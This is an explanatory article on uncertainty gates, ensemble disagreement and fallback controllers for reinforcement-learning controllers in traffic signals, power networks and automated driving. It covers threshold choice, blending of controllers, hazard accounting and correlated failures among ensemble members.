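# Uncertainty gates and ensembles for reinforcement-learning controllers in transport and other infrastructure

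## Learned controllers in infrastructure and the problem of unfamiliar conditions

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that raise a numerical score. Researchers have applied it to traffic signals, electricity networks, cooling plants and other infrastructure, as an alternative to fixed schedules, hand-written rules and mathematical optimisation. Training produces a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. A policy that works well in conditions resembling its training may work badly in unfamiliar ones. One proposed remedy is an *uncertainty gate*, which estimates how uncertain the policy's output is and compares the estimate with a threshold. The estimate often comes from the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a set of models trained separately for the same task. When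 the estimate is too high, the gate gives control to a *fallback controller*, a conventional or conservative system such as an ordinary signal program. This helps only if the estimate rises when the policy would do harm and the fallback controller then does better.

### A traffic signal as an example

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller for a simulated four-legged intersection. At each decision point, the controller observes the number of vehicles in every approach lane and how long each green light has lasted. Its action is to choose which of eight pairs of compatible traffic movements receives green next. It then receives a reward equal to the negative sum of the delays of all vehicles at the intersection, with each delay divided by a maximum of 300 seconds. The best possible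 reward is therefore zero.

A controller that simply took the action with the best immediate reward would do poorly, because a green light now affects the queues of the next several minutes. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, a review of reinforcement learning for traffic signals, give the example of clearing one intersection and so congesting another. Reinforcement learning handles this with a value function, written Q(s, a): the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. In symbols,

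Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Each possible next state contributes its immediate reward r plus the value of the best action from that point, weighted by its probability. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Kwesiga and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a delay one hundred decisions ahead counts for about 37% of the same delay now. Given the true Q, the best policy is easy to state: in each state, take the action with the highest value.

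Nobody knows the true Q for a real intersection. Early methods kept a table with one entry for every state and action, which becomes impossible once the state includes a vehicle count for each of a dozen lanes. Current methods use a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs approximate the values. Some algorithms train a network to estimate Q and derive the policy from it. Others, including the one Kwesiga and colleagues used, train an "actor" network to select actions and a "critic" network to estimate value.

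The same terms apply to a power network. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, describes a controller for a local electricity grid. The controller's observation includes voltages, generator outputs, battery charge and forecasts, and its actions set generators, batteries and transformer taps. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, with penalties for voltages outside their limits and for overloaded lines.

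### Why such controllers appeal, and how they learn

The case for learned controllers rests on the limits of existing ones. A fixed-time signal follows a plan that engineers derived from past traffic counts, and it cannot respond when traffic differs from those counts. Actuated control, the prevailing practice according to Kwesiga and colleagues, uses detectors and simple rules to extend or end a green light. Adaptive systems such as SCATS and SCOOT adjust timings across a whole network, but they depend on traffic-flow models. A reinforcement-learning policy needs no explicit model to predict traffic, and once trained it computes an action quickly. Zhang makes a similar case for electricity: solar panels, batteries and small generators make the grid's behaviour random and link each decision to later ones, and a trained policy can compute an action faster than an optimiser that solves the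 problem afresh each time.

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. Kwesiga and colleagues ran their training for 5,000 episodes, each an hour of simulated traffic, or roughly 208 days at a single intersection, though learning levelled off after about 500 to 1,250 episodes. Early in training a policy acts almost at random, and no road authority could allow that on a live junction. Developers therefore use simulators, which can run many copies of an intersection in parallel and in which crashes and gridlock harm no one. The most popular simulator in traffic research, SUMO, moves individual vehicles according to equations for how drivers follow the car in front.

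A policy can also learn without experiments on the street, from logs of what an earlier controller or human drivers did, sometimes through a model of the traffic fitted to those logs. This avoids the errors of a hand-built simulator, but a log contains only the situations that occurred and the actions that somebody took. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) uses this approach for roads that automated and human-driven cars share. It fits several networks to the same data and treats wide disagreement among their predictions as a sign of thin coverage, because the predictions generally agree where the data cover conditions well.

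A simulator leaves out something of the street at every step of the loop. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, sort the omissions by the part of the problem they affect:

- Observation: real detectors are noisy, fail, or cover only the last few metres before the stop line.
- Action: a real signal may count down before the requested change takes effect, and its program may forbid the change altogether.
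- Transition, meaning how one traffic state leads to the next: rain, snow and heavily loaded vehicles alter how traffic accelerates and brakes.
- Reward: a city may care about emissions, safety and fairness, which the simulator's score leaves out.

### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in training and those in operation. The term comes from statistics and means that the inputs follow one probability distribution during training and another afterwards. Some shift is present from the first day of operation, for the reasons just listed, and more appears as the world changes.

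Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, were among the first to study the problem for neural-network signal controllers. Their three cases have remained standard: demand surges, incidents that reduce road capacity, and sensor failures caused by weather, an obstructed camera, a broken communication link or poor maintenance. In their simulation of the hours before a special event, traffic towards one side of the intersection doubles for two hours out of four. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) adds the transfer of a policy to a different road network, and notes that methods for filling in missing sensor readings do not help with surges or new layouts. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) treats incidents as even more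 disruptive, since they can block a lane or a whole intersection and send traffic elsewhere at once.

Zhang's examples of unfamiliar conditions in power networks include air-conditioning demand in a heatwave, new charging habits among electric vehicle owners, storm damage to solar panels, and failed inverters (the devices that connect the panels to the grid). He also lists slow changes, such as corroding connectors and ageing cables, whose effects build up but at any moment look much like noise. Attackers can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose by feeding false measurements into the control system.

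Any method that judges familiarity from the observation alone will detect a surge much more easily than a dead detector or a blockage further down the road. During a surge, the observation contains vehicle counts higher than any in training. A dead detector that reports zero gives the controller the same number as an empty lane, and training contained plenty of empty lanes. A blockage may leave the counts at the intersection ordinary for a while, even though a green light no longer has its usual effect.

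The size of a shift also matters. Kwesiga and colleagues scored the difference between demand patterns on a scale where 0 means identical. A policy trained on one pattern performed much better on a pattern at distance 0.216 than on one at 0.603. Because unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, a gate needs a threshold.

A neural network produces an output even when conditions are outside the range of its training, with no indication that they are. It applies a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps to any list of numbers of the right length. The actor network of Kwesiga and colleagues converts its output into probabilities for the eight actions, which always sum to one. A probability of 0.97 means that one action scored far above the rest. It does not show whether training included anything like the present situation, because no step compares the input with the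 training data. Training constrains the outputs only near the examples it used. Elsewhere they depend on how the weights happen to extrapolate, and Zhang warns that the result can be a confident action that is poor or unsafe, such as one that pushes voltages past their limits.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate has to separate two sources of unpredictability. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the system, and more data does not reduce it. With ten years of counts at an intersection, an engineer can work out the average number of cars that arrive per minute on a weekday morning, but not whether four or nine will arrive in the next minute. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of training data or knowledge. If no training episode included the traffic after an evening football match, the policy's value estimates for those conditions are based on little evidence,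 and simulating a few hundred such evenings would improve them.

Randomness in the system and gaps in the controller's knowledge call for different responses. A controller can still act competently in a random system by allowing for bad outcomes as well as the average. Zhang's controller therefore estimates the whole range of possible returns, so that an operator can recognise actions that look good on average but go badly in the worst case. That estimate is itself unreliable when knowledge is missing, so Zhang's design then hands control to the fallback controller. A gate that measured only total uncertainty could not tell the two kinds apart. It might hand over on every day of gusty wind and broken cloud, even though the policy has ample experience of such days and the fallback controller would face the same randomness.

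The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the equipment. Arrivals that look random to a controller with detectors only at the stop line become partly predictable after the city installs a detector two hundred metres upstream. Extra data reduces epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar conditions only when it comes from those conditions, so another year of data from quiet mornings does not reduce a controller's uncertainty about football-match traffic.

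### Gates, guards and the decision to release

An uncertainty gate checks each decision during operation. In Zhang's design, the policy controls the grid while its epistemic uncertainty stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, a slower, more conservative optimiser takes over, using an explicit model of the network.

A *safety guard*, which some papers call a shield, is a fixed rule or model-based check that blocks or changes forbidden actions during operation, without using an uncertainty estimate. Signal control has many such rules: a green must last a minimum time, yellow and all-red intervals must follow it, and conflicting movements must never have green together. Kwesiga and colleagues build these rules in by letting the policy select only actions that are feasible at each decision point. Al Rafi and colleagues test a version that replaces an illegal choice with the policy's highest-ranked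 legal one. A guard works equally well in familiar and unfamiliar traffic because it depends on the state of the lights, which the signal equipment records. However, it can still allow bad actions, such as repeatedly giving green to an empty road while a queue backs up through the previous junction, because they break no rule about clearance times.

The gate has the opposite weakness. It can catch a legal but ill-founded action if the uncertainty estimate is high, but it allows a forbidden action if the estimate is low. A designer therefore has reason to use both safeguards, and a study that reports fewer dangerous actions with both in place has to show which one caused the reduction.

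Someone must also decide whether to deploy a policy at all. This decision covers the whole policy and draws on tests, whereas gates and guards deal with single actions. Kwesiga and colleagues trained one policy on a single demand pattern and another on three. The two performed about equally on the pattern they had both been trained on, and only tests on unseen patterns showed that the narrowly trained policy was weaker. An authority that ran those tests could reject the weaker policy or send it back for more training, instead of relying on a gate to catch its mistakes on the street.

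### The Simplex architecture

Engineers paired complex controllers with simple, trusted ones long before neural networks came into use. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade software in a running plant. They argued that running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not solve this problem, because upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing and upgrading a majority lets any new bug win the vote. Simplex runs the new software beside the old and monitors its output, but does not use that output until it settles. A separate safety controller can take over if a fault would otherwise be dangerous. In their demonstration, audience members inserted bugs of their choice into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and the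 control did not degrade.

Sha gave the idea its best-known form in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (*IEEE Software*, 2001). A high-performance controller normally runs the plant, and a high-assurance controller, simple enough to verify, stands ready to take over. Foo's slides, also titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explain when to switch. Switching at the limit of safe operation is too late, just as it is too late to brake at the wall. The rule therefore uses a smaller recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can bring the plant back to its target without breaching a limit on the way. With a suitable mathematical model, engineers can calculate this region as the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. If they lack a precise model, as they often do for chemical plants, they may have to find the region by experiment. Sha's *Integrate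 Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the much older control laws of the 747, can stabilise.

Later work applied the Simplex design to learned controllers. In traditional Simplex, the simple controller keeps control once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) allowed control to return to the neural network and retrained the network during operation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) presents two applications to deep-learning systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) restates the principle as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions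 and a monitor decides whether they may affect the physical system.

An uncertainty gate keeps this arrangement but changes the switching rule. The Simplex rule depends on the physical state of the plant and is backed by an argument that the simple controller can recover from the state in which it takes over. A gate instead switches when the policy's estimated uncertainty is high. It can therefore act before the plant is in danger, and it works where nobody can calculate a recovery region, as with traffic in a city district. But a low estimate does not show that the fallback controller could still recover from the plant's current state. If the gate hands over only after queues have filled the neighbouring junctions, the fallback controller may be unable to clear the jam.

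## How an uncertainty gate is built and what it must achieve

An uncertainty gate needs several estimates of the same quantity, a score for how far they disagree, a threshold for that score, and a rule for what happens above the threshold. The estimates usually come from an ensemble or from random variations of a single network.

### Training an ensemble

Networks that start with identical weights and train on the same data in the same order end up identical, so they give the same output even in conditions missing from their training data. The members of an ensemble therefore need to differ in ways that training removes where data are plentiful but leaves in place where data are scarce.

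The simplest method is to start each network with different random weights. Training brings the networks' outputs together in familiar states, but in unfamiliar states the outputs still depend on the initial weights. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues trained ten robot controllers this way in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), updating each on its own random batches from a shared store of experience. Very early in training, the ensemble's estimates sometimes understated the uncertainty, because new networks all tend to output values near zero and so agree before they have learned much. The problem went away after a few updates.

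Resampling the data also makes the members differ. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave every record a 50% chance of entering each member's training data. This makes value estimates based on a handful of rare records vary between members, but hardly affects estimates based on thousands. However, resampling cannot create disagreement about something absent from all the records. If every reward so far has been zero, all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere. Similarly, if a grid controller is trained on logs without any overloads, every member could predict no penalty in conditions that would overload a line.

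Osband and colleagues' remedy is the randomized prior function. Each member k consists of two networks added together:

Q_k(s, a) = f(s, a; θ_k) + β · p(s, a; θ̂_k)

Training adjusts the weights θ_k of the network f until the sum f + βp fits the data. The weights θ̂_k of the prior network p are random and stay fixed, and the factor β sets how strongly p counts. In familiar states, f learns to cancel out p. In unfamiliar states, f has no data from which to learn this, so the members disagree because their prior networks differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that this procedure is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference, which means that the spread of the members matches the uncertainty that remains given the data. They have no such proof for neural networks, where the support comes from experiments.

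An ensemble's settings matter most in unfamiliar conditions, which are the hardest to test. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained a policy to drive a simulated truck across an intersection. In familiar traffic, neither β nor the number of members made much difference. When the crossing cars drove faster than any in training, ensembles with too few members or too small a β failed to flag dangerous situations. Tests in familiar traffic alone would not have revealed this problem. Too large a β, however, makes the prior hard for f to cancel.

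In reinforcement learning, the value of an action depends on the estimated value of the state that follows, so uncertainty about the later state should carry back to the earlier decision. If a signal controller's estimate of what happens once a queue reaches the next junction is uncertain, its estimate of the value of the green light that sends the queue there should be uncertain too. Osband and colleagues show that some popular training methods fail to carry this uncertainty back. In their example, a system always moves from state 1 to state 2, and the value of state 2 is uncertain. A method that treats the two values as independent and minimises the squared error between them gives state 1 zero uncertainty. An ensemble avoids this if each member learns from its own estimate of the next state's value.

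An ensemble needs extra computation mainly during training. Hoel and colleagues needed 12 hours on a desktop computer to train an ordinary policy for the intersection and 72 hours to train a ten-member ensemble with prior functions, though they had not optimised the code. Members can train in parallel, which reduces the difference.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to rely on particular combinations of them. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed using dropout to estimate uncertainty. The controller passes the same observation through the network many times, each time with different units switched off, and uses the variance of the outputs as the estimate. This requires only one trained network instead of an ensemble. Gal and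 Ghahramani argued that the procedure approximates Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process.

Osband and colleagues dispute that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. They proved that the spread stays the same if the developer duplicates every record in the training data. A network trained on a situation once therefore gives the same uncertainty as one trained on it a thousand times, although more evidence should reduce the estimate. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived. Later versions of dropout use the data to tune the rate at which units switch off, but they do not guarantee how close the result is to the Bayesian answer. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists later criticisms that the estimates are very sensitive to the dropout settings and compare badly with true Bayesian results.

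This is a serious weakness in a gate, because the score may depend more on a setting than on how much relevant data the policy was trained on. An ensemble with prior functions is better justified, but its members can still agree on a wrong answer.

### Quantile networks

A quantile network predicts the whole distribution of an action's returns, whereas an ordinary value network predicts only the average. The quantile network takes the state, the action and a number τ between 0 and 1, and outputs the return that outcomes fall below with probability τ. Training penalises overestimates and underestimates differently depending on τ. At τ = 0.1, an overestimate counts nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the output down until about one outcome in ten falls below it.

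This spread describes aleatoric uncertainty. Osband and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. After many flips, a good quantile network puts half the probability on 0 and half on 1, and further flips do not narrow that spread. Uncertainty about the coin's bias, however, shrinks with every flip. A gate that used the spread of returns to measure this second kind of uncertainty would still hand over control after a million flips.

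Hoel and colleagues combined the two methods in the intersection study by training an ensemble of ten quantile networks. For each action, the ensemble produced a grid of predicted returns, with a row for each member and a column for each quantile. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, they averaged over the members and took the variance across the quantiles. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they averaged over the quantiles and took the variance across the members.

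A grid of three members and three quantiles shows the effect. If every member predicts returns of 4, 10 and 16, the aleatoric variance is 24 and the epistemic variance is zero, because the members all predict the same highly random outcome. If the same nine numbers are rearranged so that one member predicts 4 at every quantile, another 10 and the third 16, the aleatoric variance is zero and the epistemic variance is 24.

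A gate can set a limit on each variance. In one of Hoel and colleagues' episodes, a car slowly approaches the intersection behind another car that has just turned off. The policy controlling the truck predicts that the slow car will turn too, so it would choose to go. But it also predicts a small chance of a collision, so the aleatoric variance is high (12.0), and a limit below that figure makes the truck wait. Handing over control makes sense here, even though the policy's training included plenty of such traffic, because waiting shows which way the car will go.

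### From disagreement to a threshold

Suppose the five members of an ensemble estimate the value of one action at 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 9.8, and of another at 12, 8, 11, 7 and 12. Both actions have a mean of 10, so a policy that used only the mean would rank them equally. The standard deviations are about 0.14 and 2.1. Dividing each by the mean gives about 0.014 and 0.21, so a threshold of 0.02 accepts only the first action.

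Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used this ratio, the coefficient of variation, for a simulated truck on a one-way highway. Its advantage is that it does not depend on the units of the reward. If the developer multiplies every reward by ten, the standard deviation and the mean both grow tenfold, so the ratio stays the same.

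The ratio is unreliable when the mean is close to zero. Subtracting 9.9 from all five values of the first action gives 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. The members disagree as much as before, but the mean is now 0.1 and the ratio has risen from 0.014 to 1.4. Adding a constant to every reward can cause such a shift without changing the best action. Negative values cause the opposite error. A traffic controller whose reward is minus the total delay has only negative values, so its ratio is negative and passes any positive threshold, unless the designer divides by the absolute value of the mean.

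In their intersection study a year later, Hoel and colleagues used the variance itself. The variance works at any mean, but the threshold depends on the size of the rewards, so a developer who rescales them must reset the threshold. Some designs measure disagreement about something other than value. Rana and colleagues compare the actions that the members recommend. Their formula also includes the random variation that each member adds to its actions to explore, so the score does not measure disagreement alone. Li, in *RSCA*, compares predictions of how the system's state will change.

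A common way to choose the threshold is to record the score in familiar conditions and set the limit somewhat above its normal range. In the highway study, the ratio for the chosen action settled at around 0.01, with little variation, after about four million training steps, and Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. The ratio exceeded 0.2 with an oncoming vehicle, which the one-way training never included. The margin was much smaller in other cases. When a car approached from behind at 55 metres per second, far above any speed in training, the threshold fell narrowly between the ratio for the dangerous action, changing lanes (above 0.025), and the ratio for the safe one, staying in lane and braking gently (about 0.015).

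Testing a gate in familiar conditions shows how often it will hand over to the fallback controller needlessly. If a traffic signal makes a decision every five seconds and the threshold is the 99th percentile of scores in those conditions, the gate will hand over about 170 of the 17,280 daily decisions even when nothing is wrong. Such tests reveal little about missed hazards, when the policy acts dangerously and the gate leaves it in control. To count those, a developer has to test the gate in situations where the policy fails.

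The threshold also sets the balance between safety and performance, and developers can adjust it without retraining the policy. Hoel and colleagues varied the limit on aleatoric uncertainty in dense traffic of the kind used in training, with a single quantile network:

| Limit on the standard deviation of returns | Collisions (% of episodes) | Mean crossing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.7 | 33.0 |
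| 4.0 | 0.9 | 33.5 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 34.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 39.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |

The loosest limit removed nearly half the collisions and added half a second per crossing, but removing the last 0.2 percentage points added 22 seconds. With the full ensemble, an aleatoric limit of 1.5 left collisions in 0.3% of episodes, with a mean crossing time of 47.2 seconds. Adding an epistemic limit eliminated the collisions and raised the time only to 48.9 seconds, whereas tightening the aleatoric limit until no collisions remained raised it to 71.1 seconds. Measuring both kinds of uncertainty therefore helped even in familiar traffic, perhaps because some dangerous situations came up only rarely in training. The collision rates are a poor guide to real roads, because Hoel and colleagues had the simulated cars ignore the truck rather than brake for it, to make differences between policies easier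 to see.

A threshold can also apply to a whole policy before release. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes such a check for a four-legged robot. The researchers recorded ten runs of a safe default policy on the real robot and used the recordings to calculate how much the new policy's value networks disagreed. The check blocked one policy because this variance was high, even though the policy had walked stably in simulation.

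### Acting on the score

The most direct response to a high score is to switch controllers. In Hoel and colleagues' intersection study, the policy takes the action with the highest mean value if the variance is below the limit, and otherwise a backup policy acts. The backup policy stops the truck if it can still stop before the intersection. If it can't, the backup policy takes the learned policy's recommended action, because stopping in the middle of the crossing could cause more collisions. The handover then has no effect, however accurate the score is. Zhang's grid controller applies a similar threshold before it hands over to an optimiser.

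Another use is to discard individual actions and leave the policy to choose among the rest. A controller for a cooling plant might accept an action only if

μ + k · σ ≤ L

where μ is the ensemble's mean prediction of the resulting temperature, σ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions, L is the permitted maximum and k sets the margin. Suppose the limit is 25 °C and k is 2. An action with a predicted temperature of 24.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 passes, because the sum is 24.6. One with 24.2 and 0.6 fails at 25.4, although its mean prediction is also within the limit. A learned cooling controller has used a filter of this kind in real operation. If the prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a margin of two standard deviations would leave about a 2% chance of exceeding the limit when an action only just passes. Nothing in ensemble training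 ensures that they do, so k needs testing as much as any other threshold.

The highway truck also discarded actions, so it could respond to the speeding car by braking gently in its lane. It used its fallback action, braking at 4 metres per second squared, only when no action passed the gate. This happened when the truck detected a stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead, a situation absent from training. An ordinary policy trained on the same traffic braked too late and hit the stopped vehicle.

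A filter without an independent fallback must still choose an action when every action looks bad. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict the risk ρ that each action will soon lead to a safety violation. Their controller discards actions above a risk limit, and if none remains, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. It then relies on the risk model in the situations where that model may be least reliable.

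Liu and colleagues use ensemble disagreement only to rank the actions that pass. They value each action at (1 − ρ) times the highest estimate in the ensemble plus ρ times the lowest, where ρ is the predicted risk. For the two actions above, a risk of 0.1 gives the agreed action a value of about 10.2 and the disputed one 11.5, so the controller picks the disputed action. At a risk of 0.8 the values are about 9.9 and 8.0, and it picks the agreed one. The rule therefore penalises disagreement only when the predicted risk is high. In simulated insulin dosing, it kept adult patients' blood glucose in the target range 82% of the time, the best result of the methods compared. This does not show that it would respond safely to a hazard that the risk model had missed.

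### Blending two controllers

Bayesian Controller Fusion, Rana and colleagues' method, does not switch at all. Both the learned policy and a conventional controller express their recommendation as a normal distribution, with a mean action and a variance. The method multiplies the two distributions, which produces another normal distribution with the mean

μ = (μ_p · σ_c² + μ_c · σ_p²) / (σ_p² + σ_c²)

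where p stands for the policy and c for the conventional controller. Each recommendation is weighted by the other's variance, so the more certain controller has more influence. Suppose the policy recommends a speed of 0.8 and the conventional controller 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, the policy receives 90% of the weight and the blended speed is 0.74. If it rises to 0.9, the policy's weight falls to 10% and the speed to 0.26.

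Rana and colleagues tested the method on real robots with policies trained only in simulation. A wheeled robot had to follow two routes through a cluttered office. The policy alone collided on both. The conventional controller completed them in 274 and 277 seconds, and the blend of the two in 135 and 117. In a separate task, a robot arm had to reach a target while keeping its joints in a position from which it could move easily. The policy alone succeeded in 78.6% of trials. The blend matched the conventional controller's 98.2% success rate and kept the arm in better positions.

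The conventional controllers had no natural variance, because they always gave the same action for the same input. Rana and colleagues simulated sensor noise to obtain a variance, but the result was usually so small that they used a minimum value set by hand instead. This minimum works much like a threshold, and the lower it is, the more it favours the conventional controller over the policy.

Averaging can also produce an action that neither controller would choose. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, both with high confidence, the blended action is to go straight ahead. This conflict does not show up in the variance of the product, which is always smaller than either original variance. Rana and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a distribution with more than one peak. The method also needs actions that have a meaningful average. It could combine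 two settings for a pump or a battery, but a traffic signal has no setting halfway between green for one road and green for another.

### Preventing rapid alternation

When the score hovers around the threshold, a gate can switch back and forth rapidly. A thermostat avoids this through hysteresis, with separate temperatures for turning the heating on and off. A gate can likewise hand over control when the score exceeds 0.02 and return it only after the score falls below 0.01.

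Li tested a related method on toy tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. RSCA switches between a fast policy and a slower planner, which searches for a good sequence of actions with the help of an ensemble of models. It has only one threshold, but smooths the signal over time:

α_t = β · α_{t−1} + (1 − β) · g_t

Here g_t is close to 1 when the ensemble's disagreement is well above the threshold and close to 0 when it is well below. The smoothed signal α_t is the probability that the planner acts. The factor β, unrelated to the β used for prior functions, sets how much of the previous signal remains at each step.

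With heavy noise added to the ensemble's observations, a gate without smoothing switched modes 25.1 times per episode on average, while a smoothed gate with β at 0.9 switched once. But smoothing slows the response to real danger. If g_t jumps from 0 to 1, the planner's probability takes seven steps to pass one half, which agrees with the delay of 5 to 10 steps that Li reports. When Li raised the simulated gravity to its maximum, the smoothed gate failed in 20% of episodes and the one without smoothing in none. Elsewhere Li puts the extra failures at about 3% for similar conditions, so the size of the increase is unclear. Li leaves true dual thresholds to future work. On a road or grid, an acceptable delay would depend on how quickly the system can become unsafe.

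### Counting the hazards

Whichever rule it uses, a system that passes control between a policy and a fallback controller can fail in three places:

total hazards = hazards the gate misses + hazards under the fallback controller + hazards caused by switching

In a hypothetical example, a policy working alone fails in 40 of 1,000 episodes. A gate hands over 100 episodes, an episode handover rate of 10%, including 32 of the 40 that would have failed. It misses the other 8 hazards. If the fallback controller fails in 5% of the episodes it receives, it adds 5 failures, for a total of 13. If it fails in 32% of them, it adds 32 and the total is 40 again, so the gate has not reduced failures. Any failures caused by switching would add to these totals.

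| Arrangement | Failures under the policy | Failures under the fallback | Total per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Gate, fallback fails in 5% | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Gate, fallback fails in 32% | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Random handover of 100 episodes, fallback fails in 5% | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Fallback alone, fails in 5% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The break-even point of 32% is the failure rate that the policy would have had in the episodes that the gate hands over. In general, let p be the policy's failure rate when it works alone, r the share of its failures that fall in those episodes, h the episode handover rate, f the fallback controller's failure rate in them, and s the rate of failures caused by switching. The total failure rate is

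(1 − r) · p + h · f + s

and the gate reduces it only if r · p is greater than h · f + s. The value of f has to come from the episodes that the gate actually selects. These are unusual by design, and a conventional controller that fails in 5% of ordinary episodes may well fail more often in a flood or after a major accident. At 20%, the total in the example would be 28 instead of 13.

Handing over 100 episodes at random gives 41 failures on average. A random selection contains about 4 of the 40 episodes in which the policy would fail, which leaves 36, and the fallback controller adds 5. Any gate should beat random handover at the same rate, because a reliable fallback controller reduces failures no matter how the system decides when to use it. If the fallback controller failed in only 1% of episodes, handing over half of all episodes at random would cut the total from 40 to 25. Comparing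 the gated system only with the policy alone therefore cannot separate the benefit of the uncertainty estimate from that of the fallback controller.

The random version must match the gate in the length of its handovers as well as their number. If a real gate hands over for two minutes at a time, a random one that decides again every few seconds will switch far more often and cause more failures of its own. A fairer test moves the real gate's handover periods to randomly chosen times or episodes. Evaluators also need to know what the policy would have done without the gate. In a simulator, they can find out by running the same episode with and without the gate, using the same random events, but they cannot rerun a day of real traffic.

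The early studies did not include this comparison. Hoel and colleagues compared gated policies with ungated ones, and Rana and colleagues compared the blend with each controller alone. Li ran a random gate, with the planner active half the time, but used it to check for hysteresis. In the intersection study, the backup policy stops the truck, so extra stops at random moments might also have prevented some collisions. The collision figures therefore measure the effect of the whole arrangement without isolating the contribution of the uncertainty estimate.

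## When ensemble members agree and are wrong

An ensemble can detect danger only if its members disagree when the policy is about to do harm. If they all make the same mistake, the uncertainty score stays low and the gate misses the hazard.

### Shared causes of error

Suppose that five members are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in 0.1⁵ of cases, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of cases contain something that misleads every member, and that the members' errors are independent in the other 95%. Each member can still be wrong in 10% of cases overall, so testing the members individually would not reveal the difference. But all five are now wrong in at least 5% of cases, 5,000 times as often as before, and adding more members would not bring that rate below 5%.

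Ensemble members can make the same mistakes because they usually learn from the same simulator or logs, maximise the same reward, have the same architecture and receive the same observations. Random initial weights, resampled data and prior functions make them differ where training data are scarce, but not where the data are plentiful and wrong. If a simulator lets loaded lorries brake like cars, every member learns the same error over thousands of episodes, and longer training makes their outputs more alike.

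### Independently written programs

Engineers used disagreement between programs as a warning long before they had ensembles of neural networks. Knight and Leveson mention two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' results differed. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected after a set delay if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Each system works like an uncertainty gate with an ensemble of two. The case for such designs depended on the assumption that programs written separately would fail independently.

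Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and checked the results against a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the rest were correct in more than 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

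Some of these failures came from the same misunderstanding. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a straight line. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Another shared fault, in which four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, made them fail together in only eight cases.

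The experiment shows that separate development does not guarantee independent failures. The tenfold excess comes from one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson said that it might not extend to others. They also counted two programs as failing together even if their wrong results differed, and a gate would detect such a difference. However, the students chose their own algorithms, while the members of a typical ensemble all come from one training program and differ only in their random numbers, so their failures are likely to be more alike.

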